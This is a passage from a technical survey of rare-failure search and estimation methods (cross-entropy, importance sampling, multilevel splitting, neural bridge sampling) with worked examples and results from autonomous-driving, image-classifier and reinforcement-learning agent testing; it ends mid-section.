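
σ² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a system has a single input x, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when x is at least 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, and the score is x. If earlier rounds have moved the proposal's mean to 2 and left its standard deviation at 1, the weight is the original bell curve divided by the proposal's, or w = e^(2 − 2x).

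The proposal now produces ten samples: 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.9. To keep the arithmetic short, we take the three highest as the elites, so the level is 2.8.

| x | Weight w | w × x |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.0273 | 0.0765 |
| 3.2 | 0.0123 | 0.0393 |
| 3.9 | 0.0030 | 0.0118 |
| Sum | 0.0426 | 0.1276 |

The new mean is 0.1276/0.0426, or about 2.99, and the same weights give a standard deviation of 0.31. The weighted mean is lower than the plain average of the three samples, 3.3, because the sample at 2.8 has nine times the weight of the one at 3.9, which the original distribution would hardly ever produce.

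### Dropping the weights gives a box with a soft edge

When the aim is only to find a high score, the starting distribution is arbitrary and there is no original probability to recover. The optimising version of the method therefore fits each new proposal to the elites with every weight set to 1.

This is close to what SRC does. In the earlier example, SRC's new box ran from 31 to 58 in the first coordinate. If the ten best points are spread evenly over that range, the cross-entropy method would fit a bell curve with mean 44.5 and standard deviation 7.8, which puts about 0.4% of its samples above 65. The curve has no sharp cutoff like the box's, but it almost never samples points far outside the range. A coordinate above 90 would turn up about three times in a billion draws.

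The weights also affect how far the search can move. The table shows both versions applied to the system that fails at x = 4, with the best 10% as elites and batches so large that chance does not affect the results.

| Round | Mean, with weights | Standard deviation | Mean, without weights | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.41 | 1.76 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.31 | 2.48 | 0.17 |
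| 3 | 3.31 | 0.27 | 2.77 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 0.23 | 2.90 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 0.22 | 2.95 | 0.01 |

Without weights, each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.41 and moves the mean by about 1.76 times the old standard deviation. These moves total 2.98, so the search stops one unit short of the failure, even though the score rises all the way there. The Luus–Jaakola box can stop early for the same reason. A user can avoid this by starting with a much wider bell curve. The weighted version keeps going because its weights undo the narrowing of the earlier proposals, so each fit approximates the original distribution above the current level.

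When inputs take discrete values, the search can permanently stop sampling some of them. De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the optimising version on a hidden string of ten binary digits, scoring each guess by the number of digits it gets right. Each round draws 50 guesses, keeps the best five, and sets the probability of a 1 in each position to the share of those five that have a 1 there. The search found the string in three rounds. After the first round, four of the ten probabilities were already exactly 0 or 1, so those digits could no longer change. All four happened to be right. When five guesses are kept, a digit that has no effect on the score has a one in 16 chance of becoming fixed in the first round.

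Their remedy is to move only part of the way to the new fit, typically 40% to 90%. With a 70% step, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.15 instead of 0. That gives the digit more chances to reappear, but if it keeps missing from the elites, its probability still shrinks geometrically. This is too fast to satisfy Solis and Wets's convergence condition, as it was when the probabilities of a language model's response openings halved.

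### When the weighted estimate can be trusted

The final importance-sampling estimate is unbiased for any number of samples, however badly the earlier rounds went, as long as it uses a fresh batch of samples and the last proposal covers every possible failure. A bell curve formally meets the coverage condition because it never reaches zero.

A proposal with formal coverage can still give a useless estimate. In the one-input system, the best-fitting bell curve has mean 4.23 and standard deviation 0.22. Above 4.23, its density falls much faster than the original distribution's, so the weights of rare large samples grow without limit. The estimate has infinite variance whenever the proposal's variance is at most half the original's, and here the proposal's variance is about a twentieth of the original's. Most batches will give estimates that are somewhat too low, and very rarely a batch will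 give one that is enormously too high.

A simple fix in this case is to update only the mean and leave the standard deviation at 1. Then 10,000 samples give a relative error of about 2%, while naive Monte Carlo would need about 70 million for the same accuracy. The five-link network doesn't have this problem because its lengths follow exponential distributions and every fitted average is larger than the original, which caps the weight of any sample at about 280.

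The number of inputs is a harder limit. Suppose a system has many independent bell-curve inputs that have no effect on failure, and 100 elites of equal weight. By chance alone, the fitted mean of each of these inputs will be off by about a tenth of the input's standard deviation. Each error has little effect by itself, but the weights multiply across inputs. With 96 inputs, as in the intersection simulation of Wang and colleagues, these errors cut the effective sample size by a factor of about 2.6. With 1,000 inputs, the factor is about 22,000. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) note in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* that proposals with a single peak break down in problems with many variables, and that proposals with several peaks are hard to fit in such problems.

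A proposal with a single peak may also concentrate on one of several failure regions and rarely sample the others. Splitting has the same weakness.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs neither a family of proposals nor weights. It writes the failure probability as a product over a series of rising score levels L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ, the last of which is the failure threshold:

p = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₘ | S ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

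Here S is the score, and each factor after the first is the probability that a sample passes one level given that it has passed the level before. Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each one.

*Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. In the classical form, the user fixes the levels beforehand and copies every sample that passes one. The number of copies has to match the fraction of samples that pass. If a tenth of the samples pass each level and each survivor is replaced by 20 copies, the population doubles at each level. With five copies it halves, and may die out before it reaches the threshold. The user seldom knows the system well enough to choose the right number.

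Adaptive splitting lets the samples set the levels. It scores a batch of N samples, puts the level where a chosen fraction p₀ of them pass, discards the rest, and refills the batch with new samples from above the level. Once at least a fraction p₀ of the batch reaches the threshold, the estimate is

p ≈ p₀^(number of levels passed) × (share of the last batch that fails)

For example, if p₀ = 0.1, the run passes five levels, and 230 of the last 1,000 samples are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.23, or 2.3 in a million. Unlike naive Monte Carlo, the adaptive version never returns an estimate of zero. If it does not reach the threshold, it keeps adding levels until the budget runs out.

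### Copying the survivors and moving them

Identical copies would add no information, so the copies have to diverge from one another while staying above the level. This is harder in some systems than in others.

Cérou and Guyader estimate how likely a random process that drifts back towards zero is to reach a high barrier before it returns to zero. Because the future of the process depends only on its present position, they can replace a discarded path by starting a new one at the level and running it with fresh randomness. The new path is an exact draw from the paths that reach that level. In a test with a known probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, their estimate from 20,000 paths was within about 5%. Naive Monte Carlo would need more than a trillion paths for a typical error of that size.

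Most systems do not allow such an exact restart, because their inputs are a list of numbers fixed before the run. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, use MCMC moves instead, in a form of splitting that engineers call subset simulation. They demonstrate it on an oscillator shaken by random noise and on a simulated five-storey building in an earthquake.

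Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, set out the moves in detail. Each survivor starts a chain, and one step of the chain goes like this:

1. For each input number separately, propose a small random change, and accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, applied to that number's original distribution alone.
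2. Combine the accepted changes into a candidate, run the system on it, and compute the score.
3. If the score is at or above the current level, the candidate becomes the next sample. Otherwise the next sample is a repeat of the current one.

An ordinary Metropolis–Hastings step would change all the numbers at once and accept or reject them together. An earthquake record may consist of 1,000 numbers, so the acceptance probability would nearly always be tiny and the chain would almost never move. Accepting or rejecting each number separately lets some change while others stay.

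These chains don't need the long warm-up that MCMC chains normally need before their samples follow the right distribution. Each chain starts from a survivor, which was drawn from the original distribution restricted to scores above the previous level. Because the survivor also passed the new level, it already follows the original distribution restricted to scores above the new level.

The moves are still necessary. If every candidate were rejected, 1,000 samples would include only 100 distinct survivors after the first level, ten after the second and one after the third, and the search could never improve on the best of its original samples. The moves must mix within each level, meaning that they carry a chain across the whole region above the level in a reasonable number of steps.

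The main setting the user can adjust is the size of the proposed changes. Tiny changes barely move each sample, and huge ones mostly land below the level. Zuev and colleagues recommend a size at which between 30% and 50% of the candidates are accepted, and they found that changes that are too large do less harm than changes that are too small. The gain from choosing the best sizes is modest. For a probability of one in a million, they cut the error to about 80% of what a fixed default gave.

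### One in a million with six levels

Take p = one in a million, p₀ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples at each level, so that there are six levels. If all the samples were independent, the squared relative error at one level would be

(1 − p₀)/(N p₀) = 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009

which is an error of about 9.5%. Squared relative errors of independent factors add up, so for the product they come to 6 × 0.009 = 0.054. The square root is 0.23, a relative error of about 23%.

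This takes about 6,000 samples. Naive Monte Carlo would produce an average of 0.006 failures from that many, and would need 18.5 million samples to match the 23% error. Reducing the error to 10% takes 32,400 samples with splitting (5,400 per level) and 100 million with naive Monte Carlo.

Splitting's advantage over naive Monte Carlo grows as the failure probability p gets smaller. At a fixed relative error, the number of samples naive Monte Carlo needs rises in proportion to 1/p. Splitting needs more levels for a smaller p, and more samples per level to keep the total error down, so the number of samples it needs rises with the square of the number of levels. When p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, splitting needs four times as many samples and naive Monte Carlo needs a million times as many.

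The 23% is an ideal figure, because samples from the same chain resemble each other. Zuev and colleagues account for this with a correlation factor γ, which is zero for independent samples:

(relative error)² ≈ m(1 − p₀)(1 + γ)/(N p₀)

where m is the number of levels. With γ = 3, the error doubles to 46%. In the standard algorithm each survivor starts a chain of ten samples and counts as the first of them, so the six levels take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs of the system. To get closer to the ideal, one can take several moves between the samples one keeps. Ten moves for every sample after the first level would bring the total to about 51,000 runs, still far below 18.5 million.

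By the same formula, ideal splitting would need around 300,000 runs, or 1.3 million with γ = 3, for the rarest collisions in the simulation of Wang and colleagues. Naive Monte Carlo took 707 million runs to reach the same accuracy. Whether splitting would come close to the ideal in practice depends on how well small changes to the sensor errors lead from one near-miss to another.

The fraction p₀ needs little tuning. Zuev and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed total number of samples, the error is smallest near p₀ = 0.2 and hardly changes between 0.1 and 0.3. The error is about 5% above its minimum at p₀ = 0.1, but would be about 74% above it at 0.01, because each level then involves estimating a small probability.

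Papaioannou and colleagues warn that the common formula for estimating error from a single run understates the true error in most cases. The formula treats the levels as independent and ignores any correlation between chains, even though the samples that survive one level are used to generate the next. Repeating the whole run several times from new random samples and comparing the results gives a more realistic estimate.

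### What is exact and what holds only in the limit

Splitting with fixed levels gives an unbiased estimate at any sample size if each copy continues independently, as in Cérou and Guyader's process. This is harder to show for adaptive levels, because the same samples are used to set each level and to estimate the chance of passing it. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) proves that the adaptive estimate is also unbiased, however many samples are discarded each round, if every replacement is an exact draw from the distribution above the level.

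Papaioannou and colleagues, however, report a bias proportional to 1/N, even with independent samples. Exactly where the level is set can explain the disagreement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples survive. If the level equals the best discarded score, the errors cancel on average. If it equals the worst surviving score, the expected estimate is too high by a factor of 100/99 at each level, or about 5% over five levels. That is small compared with a random error of 23%, and Papaioannou and colleagues also consider the bias negligible.

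Other guarantees hold only as the number of samples grows without limit. Cérou and Guyader proved for their one-dimensional process that the adaptive estimate then converges to the true probability, and that its errors follow a bell curve. In this limit, the squared relative error is the same as for fixed levels in the best possible positions, so the user loses no accuracy by not knowing those positions. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela use a similar result to construct confidence intervals in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*. Results beyond idealised cases took longer. Cérou and Guyader (2016) still described convergence results for adaptive levels as very few in *Fluctuation analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting*, where they proved more.

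The fitting stage of the cross-entropy method has a similar guarantee. De Boer and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein that, under mild conditions, the weighted version reaches the threshold in a finite number of rounds and its fitted parameters converge to the best ones in the family as the number of samples grows. For the optimising version, they report only the empirical observation that the proposal shrank to a single point in many applications, and that point need not be the best one.

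Splitting with MCMC moves requires a chain that can reach every part of the region above the level and that sometimes stays where it is. Bell-curve steps meet this condition because they can in principle jump any distance. But as with Hide-and-Seek, the guarantee does not limit how long convergence takes, and a run of ten-step chains may give an answer far from the right one.

The adaptive theory also assumes that the score varies continuously, which *Large deviations for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* describes as key to its analysis. Distances between vehicles vary continuously, and so can scores computed from a language model's internal activations, to which later researchers applied splitting. A judge with only five possible scores violates the assumption, and if nearly all responses tie at the lowest score, the level never rises.

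## 2018 onwards: rare-failure search in driving software and neural networks

Stochastic region contraction seems to have stayed in acoustics. *Efficient Steered-Response Power Methods for Sound Source Localization Using Microphone Arrays* (2014) compared it with newer ways of locating a sound, drawing 3,000 points per box and keeping 100 until the box was 10 cm wide. *Scalable-Complexity Steered Response Power Mapping based on Low-Rank and Sparse Interpolation* (2023) still cites it. No published study appears to have used stochastic region contraction to find failures of an AI system, though someone may have used the same loop under another name. The cross-entropy method, splitting and importance sampling have been used for this purpose, mostly from 2018 onwards.

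### Other methods that shrink a region

A few methods for AI systems also narrow a search region. *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a random shrinking step to an optimisation algorithm and uses it to search for good settings, rather than failures, in a language model without access to the model's workings. *Rare Event Failure Test Case Generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2021) divides the inputs of learned controllers into regions with high and low failure probability, and concentrates the search on the high-probability regions.

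SRC's closest relative is probably an attack on image classifiers by Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*. The aim is to alter each pixel of an image by no more than a small amount, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The tester sees only the classifier's answers. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small copy of the classifier on its answers to the original image and 299 similar ones.
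2. Use the copy's internal slopes to find an altered image that fools the copy.
3. Try that image on the real classifier, and stop if it gives the wrong label.
4. Otherwise, add the image to the copy's training data, shrink the search box around it and repeat.

The new box's half-width is a fixed fraction of the distance between the last two attempts. Because each attempt lies inside the previous box, each half-width is at most that fraction of the one before. As in the Luus–Jaakola method, a new box can extend beyond the previous one, but it must stay within the original limits. Unlike SRC, the method follows the copy's slopes to pick its points, and it shrinks the box around an attempt that did not work.

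Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the method finds a failure within a fixed number of rounds, given certain assumptions about the copy. The guarantee needs assumptions because some classifiers have no failure within the permitted change.

### Hundreds of inputs on a simulated motorway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to driving software on a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway in California. The inputs, about 500 dimensions by their count, were the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 weights of a neural network that drove the five other vehicles. They trained the network on recordings of human drivers so that the original distribution would resemble ordinary traffic. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a shorter time counted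 as closer to failure.

O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the mean of each of the 404 weights to move by at most 0.01, to keep the importance weights stable with so many inputs. This made the method usable in hundreds of dimensions but limited how often failures could occur under the proposal. The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo.

Learning a proposal also takes runs. O'Kelly and colleagues first tested a car that steered mainly by lidar, which measures distances with a laser. For the rarest event, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave a probability of 12.4 in a million, with a relative error of 25%. With 100,000 runs each, the learned proposal had an error of 45% and naive Monte Carlo 71%. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have an error of about 37%, so for this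 single estimate, learning the proposal used more runs than it saved.

The result was slightly better for a car that steered by camera images, where each simulation took about 15 times as long. The cross-entropy method used 20,000 runs for the search and another 50,000 for the estimate, which had an error of 31% for the rarest event. Naive Monte Carlo would have an error of about 34% with the same 70,000 runs. For the most common of the four events tested, the cross-entropy estimate was less precise than naive Monte Carlo, even without counting the search runs.

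The cross-entropy estimates were also lower than the naive ones for all four events with the camera-based car, and for three of four with the lidar-based car. A proposal that rarely samples some of the failures typically produces this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of such a proposal because the estimates for different events come from the same runs.

The learned proposal is also useful for diagnosis. It boxed in the tested car and sped up the vehicles behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made side impacts score as more dangerous than front or rear ones. If they had defined the score differently, the search would have found other crashes.

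### Splitting for image classifiers

An image has even more inputs, at least one per pixel. For this reason, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) rejected the cross-entropy method and used splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, added a random change to every pixel within a fixed limit, and estimated the share of such changes that alter the network's answer. The score was the network's raw output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the right one, so the threshold was zero. The score rises smoothly as the network comes closer to a mistake.

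The first test of the method used a network with six inputs that judges whether the paths of two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any input breaks a given rule. Of 500 rules, 172 could be broken. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Naive Monte Carlo missed the eight rarest violations despite drawing ten billion samples for each rule. It took about three minutes per rule, compared with three seconds for splitting.

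Those three seconds depend on very fast evaluations. At every level, Webb and colleagues moved each of 10,000 samples 1,000 times, for a total of ten million evaluations. That is more than seven times as many runs as O'Kelly and colleagues made for their largest reference estimate. Splitting works with many inputs, but this version would need far too much computation for a detailed driving simulator.

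Webb and colleagues had to compromise on larger networks, using only 300 samples for an image classifier with about two million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million naive samples, and the two methods agreed where failures were common enough to compare. Images with about four times as many input numbers also needed more moves per level for similar accuracy.

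Splitting would keep adding levels forever if the network never failed, so Webb and colleagues stop it and return zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But if all the samples are stuck around a near-miss, the estimate will fall below the minimum and the method will still return zero, even though the true probability may be much higher.

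The probabilities can also show changes that are not visible in a pass-or-fail result. Webb and colleagues tracked a classifier during training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It became more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

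Both of these methods need a score that rises before the failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) assumed that a test returns only pass or fail. They tested two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing.

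A well-trained agent fails too rarely for its own runs to show which starting conditions lead to failure. The median humanoid agent, trained for 300,000 runs, failed once in 110,000. Earlier versions of the agent failed far more often, and the records from their training showed which starting conditions had led to failure. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then used its predictions to score starting conditions for the final agent.

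To find one failure, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this until the agent fails. Estimating the failure probability requires a proposal distribution. Write h(x) for the true probability of failure from starting condition x, which can lie between 0 and 1 because the run itself contains randomness. The variance of the importance-sampling estimate then depends on

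Σ P(x)² h(x) / Q(x)

This sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√h(x). Suppose one starting condition always leads to a failure and another does so 1% of the time. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) should then be ten times as large for the first as for the second, not 100 times. If every condition either always fails or never does, the formula gives the earlier ideal proposal, P restricted to the failures.

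To sample from this distribution, the method draws x from P and keeps it with probability equal to the square root of the predicted h(x). A prediction takes almost no compute compared with a run, so the method can quickly reject thousands of conditions. Errors in the prediction make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided the prediction is never zero for a condition that can fail.

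| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the probability within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the probability within a factor of 3, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The gain in computing time was smaller because the predictor had to be trained. Including that training, the search found a failure 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

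Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid agent, finding a failure this way took about 10,000 runs, already an elevenfold reduction. But one agent had learned to handle all those conditions and still failed on others, so repeating them found no failures.

The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues checked their humanoid estimate against 20 million random runs, which would contain about 180 failures at the median rate. The two agreed within a factor of three, so the predictor had not missed most of the failure probability, but it could easily have missed a new kind of failure that made up 1% of that probability.

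They did not compare their method with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, arguing that these would work badly with a pass/fail signal. That is true, but the humanoid's lowest head height during the run might have served as a continuous score, since the humanoid fails when its head drops below a set height. They did not test the older methods with that score.

The savings matter most when choosing between good systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 had never failed, so they tied for first place. Predictor-guided testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

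### Choosing disturbances one step at a time

In a driving or flying test, disturbances usually arrive in sequence. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance software, treats the search for failures as a reinforcement-learning problem. At each time step, an agent picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a gust of wind, and the simulator moves forward. The agent can base each choice on what has happened so far instead of choosing the whole sequence in advance.

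If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a run is the product of their probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(x₁, …, x_T) = ln P(x₁) + … + ln P(x_T)

The agent receives ln P(x_t) as its reward at each step, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The most likely failure therefore earns the highest total reward. The penalty usually grows with the run's distance from a failure, so that the agent can learn before causing its first crash.

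Suppose each disturbance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that its log-probability is −x²/2 plus a constant. A crash that needs ten disturbances of one standard deviation reduces the reward by 5, while one that needs a single disturbance of four standard deviations, with the other nine at zero, reduces it by 8. The first crash is about 20 times (e³) as likely as the second, so the agent will favour it.

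Adaptive stress testing can handle long sequences of inputs, but training the agent takes many runs, and the agent may learn only one way to cause a crash, as happened in Warner and colleagues' truck tests. The method also doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Even if the agent finds the most likely single failure, a million slightly less likely ones may together account for nearly all the risk.

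In a NASA poster, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino propose a way to estimate the probability of failure. They train a policy, or rule for choosing disturbances, to reproduce the main patterns among the failures, then use it as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. This works only if the policy chooses at random and could produce any of the failures. A policy that always picks the same disturbance in the same situation can't produce most of them.

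The weights also multiply over time. If the policy's disturbances differ by half a standard deviation from those in the actual failures at each of 23 steps, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 300. The poster contains no measurements, so it does not show how well policies can avoid this in practice.

### Following the slope of the score

Splitting moves its samples by random steps. If the simulator can calculate how the score changes with each input (the score's gradient), the steps can head towards failure. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses these gradients in a method called neural bridge sampling.

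A hard level gives no slope to follow, because every sample is either in or out. Neural bridge sampling replaces the levels with a ladder of distributions that gradually penalise safe samples more heavily. With S(x) for the score and L for the threshold, the distribution at rung k is proportional to

P(x) × e^(−β_k × max(0, L − S(x)))

The lowest β is zero, which leaves the original distribution P unchanged. A sample that falls short of the threshold by 2 units is weighted by a factor of 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.0025 when β is 3. Failures always have a factor of 1, so as β grows, the distribution approaches P restricted to the failures.

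Write Z_k for the average of this exponential factor under the original distribution. The failure probability is

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures at the top rung)

This has the same structure as splitting. The method estimates each ratio using samples from both neighbouring distributions, which is easy if the two overlap. It moves the samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slopes of both the original distribution and the score. At each stage, a neural network also reshapes the space to help samples move through it and to increase the overlap between neighbouring distributions.

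Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 for most estimates. The table shows typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated from the squared errors reported in their paper.

| System | Inputs | Failure probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without reshaping | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
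| Synthetic function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test. Most of its advantage seems to come from reshaping the space, because following the slopes without reshaping did worse than splitting in two tests and only slightly better on the racing agents. Ten trials are too few to show which method is better where the errors were close.

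The number of inputs does not explain which tests were hard. Splitting did well on the rocket landings, which have 100 wind inputs, but did worse than naive Monte Carlo on the hill-climbing car, which has only two inputs. The car's failure region is thin and sharply curved, so random steps mostly leave it.

Formal verification had correctly shown that the hill-climbing car's controller would not fail from any starting position in a given range, as long as the car started from rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

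The racing agents had almost the same average reward, 903 for A and 899 for B, but A had a disastrous run more than twice as often. These failure rates are uncertain. Because a simulation could take up to a minute, Sinha and colleagues limited the reference values to two million runs, with about 50 failures for A and 19 for B. For the same reason, the racing errors in the table show only how much the estimates varied, not whether they were too high or too low.

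The method needs slopes, which many simulators can't supply. For the racing game, Sinha and colleagues estimated them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses earlier runs to predict the score at untested points and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. When a simulator does provide slopes, they count a call that returns both score and slope as one call, although calculating the slope usually takes extra time.

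### Certified failure rates in 2026

A regulator cannot tell from an estimate alone how wrong it might be. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, from April 2026, Dietrich and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence. They start from a set of conditions that are safe according to a simplified model, and test it in a more realistic simulation. In their braking example, the car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second in the simplified model but only 3 in the simulation, so some of the supposedly safe conditions end in a collision.

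A Gaussian process first learns the boundary between safe and failing conditions, using only pass/fail results. Most of its test points are close to the predicted boundary or where the prediction is uncertain, and a fixed share are uniformly random. That random share satisfies Solis and Wets's condition because the search keeps sampling every part of the space.

Dietrich and colleagues then draw a shape around the predicted failures and take part of the final sample from inside it. The rest comes from the original distribution, which prevents any weight from becoming very large. If a share a of the sample comes from the predicted failure region, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − a). With N runs and an allowed probability δ that the limit is wrong, the upper limit is

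Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A good proposal makes V small. In the braking example, the gap between the limit and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many runs cut it about tenfold. With ordinary sampling, ten times as many runs cut it only about threefold.

The gain over ordinary sampling was small for a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 inputs, which had to stay within a range of heights. Both methods used a million runs. The new method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure probability and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%, while the true value was about 1.37%. The predicted region had missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues took only 15% of the sample from it.

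Failures were not especially rare in either test. The braking system failed in 0.845% of cases, and naive Monte Carlo needs only about 12,000 runs to estimate such a rate with a 10% error. For much rarer failures, the last term of the formula becomes a problem because the upper limit can't fall below it, even if the estimate is zero. With the drone test's settings and δ at one in a million, that term is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A million ordinary runs without a failure would give a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million in this way would therefore take more than 40 million runs, however good the proposal is.

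One of the paper's authors works for DNV, a company that provides safety assurance to industry. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that the certified limit also depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and how well the original distribution matches the system's actual use. More simulated runs can't correct an error in the simulator or the distribution.

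## How searches lose separate failure regions, and the repairs tried since 2010

A search can miss a whole failure region without any sign of it in the result. Every family of methods described so far can fail this way, and a small example with two peaks shows how each one does.

### A broad harmless peak and a narrow failure peak

A simple example is a search over a square with coordinates from 0 to 100, where the original distribution is uniform. The score is zero except on two cone-shaped peaks. A broad peak centred on (30, 30) covers 10% of the square and rises to 0.8. A narrow peak centred on (80, 80) covers 0.01% of the square and rises to 1. The failure threshold is 0.9, so only the tip of the narrow peak fails, and the failure probability is one in a million.

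SRC, which repeatedly draws the smallest box around its best points, starts with 1,000 random points. About 100 of them land on the harmless peak. The chance that all 1,000 miss the failure peak is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they all miss, the ten best points all lie near (30, 30), and the next box permanently excludes the failure peak.

Even when a random point hits the failure peak, the search usually still loses the peak. The point is more likely to lie on the lower slopes than near the tip, so it has only about a one in five chance of being among the ten best. If it is, the new box stretches from the harmless peak to the hit, about 55 units in each direction. Because the hit is at a corner, most of the failure peak lies outside the box, including the tip in three cases out of four. If the search draws another 1,000 points, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them lands on what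 remains.

A search could avoid losing the hit by carrying its best points into the next round. The box must then span both peaks, and it stops shrinking until all ten best points lie on the same peak. This is usually the harmless peak, because most hits on the failure peak score below 0.8.

The simplest repair is to start again with new random points. Ten independent runs have a 63% chance of hitting the failure peak at least once, the same as a single first round of 10,000 points, because both draw 10,000 points from the whole square. A 99% chance takes about 46 runs. If the hit must also be among the ten best points of its run, the chance of success in ten runs falls to about 19%.

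Restarting doesn't require knowing how many regions there are or how far apart they are, and it can find a region that no earlier sample has reached. But it finds new regions only as fast as blind sampling does, and most runs climb the harmless peak again in their later rounds.

### One bell curve for several regions

The optimising version of the cross-entropy method fits a bell curve to its elite samples. If the best 100 of the first 1,000 points all lie on the harmless peak, the fitted curve is centred on (30, 30) and has a standard deviation of about 9 in each direction. The next sample then has a chance of about 5 in 10¹⁷ of landing on the failure peak, so in practice the search has lost that region.

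If the elites come from two regions, a single bell curve must also cover the gap between them. Suppose the earlier system with one bell-curve input fails when that input is above 4 or below −4. The best single curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.2, and about two thirds of its samples fall in the safe gap. With 10,000 samples, the relative error is about 4%, compared with about 2% for two narrower curves centred on 4 and −4. The single curve therefore needs four times as many samples for the same accuracy.

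That is a small drawback, and covering the gap is much better than covering only one side. The drawback grows when the regions lie in many different directions, because the curve has to widen in each of them.

### Splitting follows the early scores

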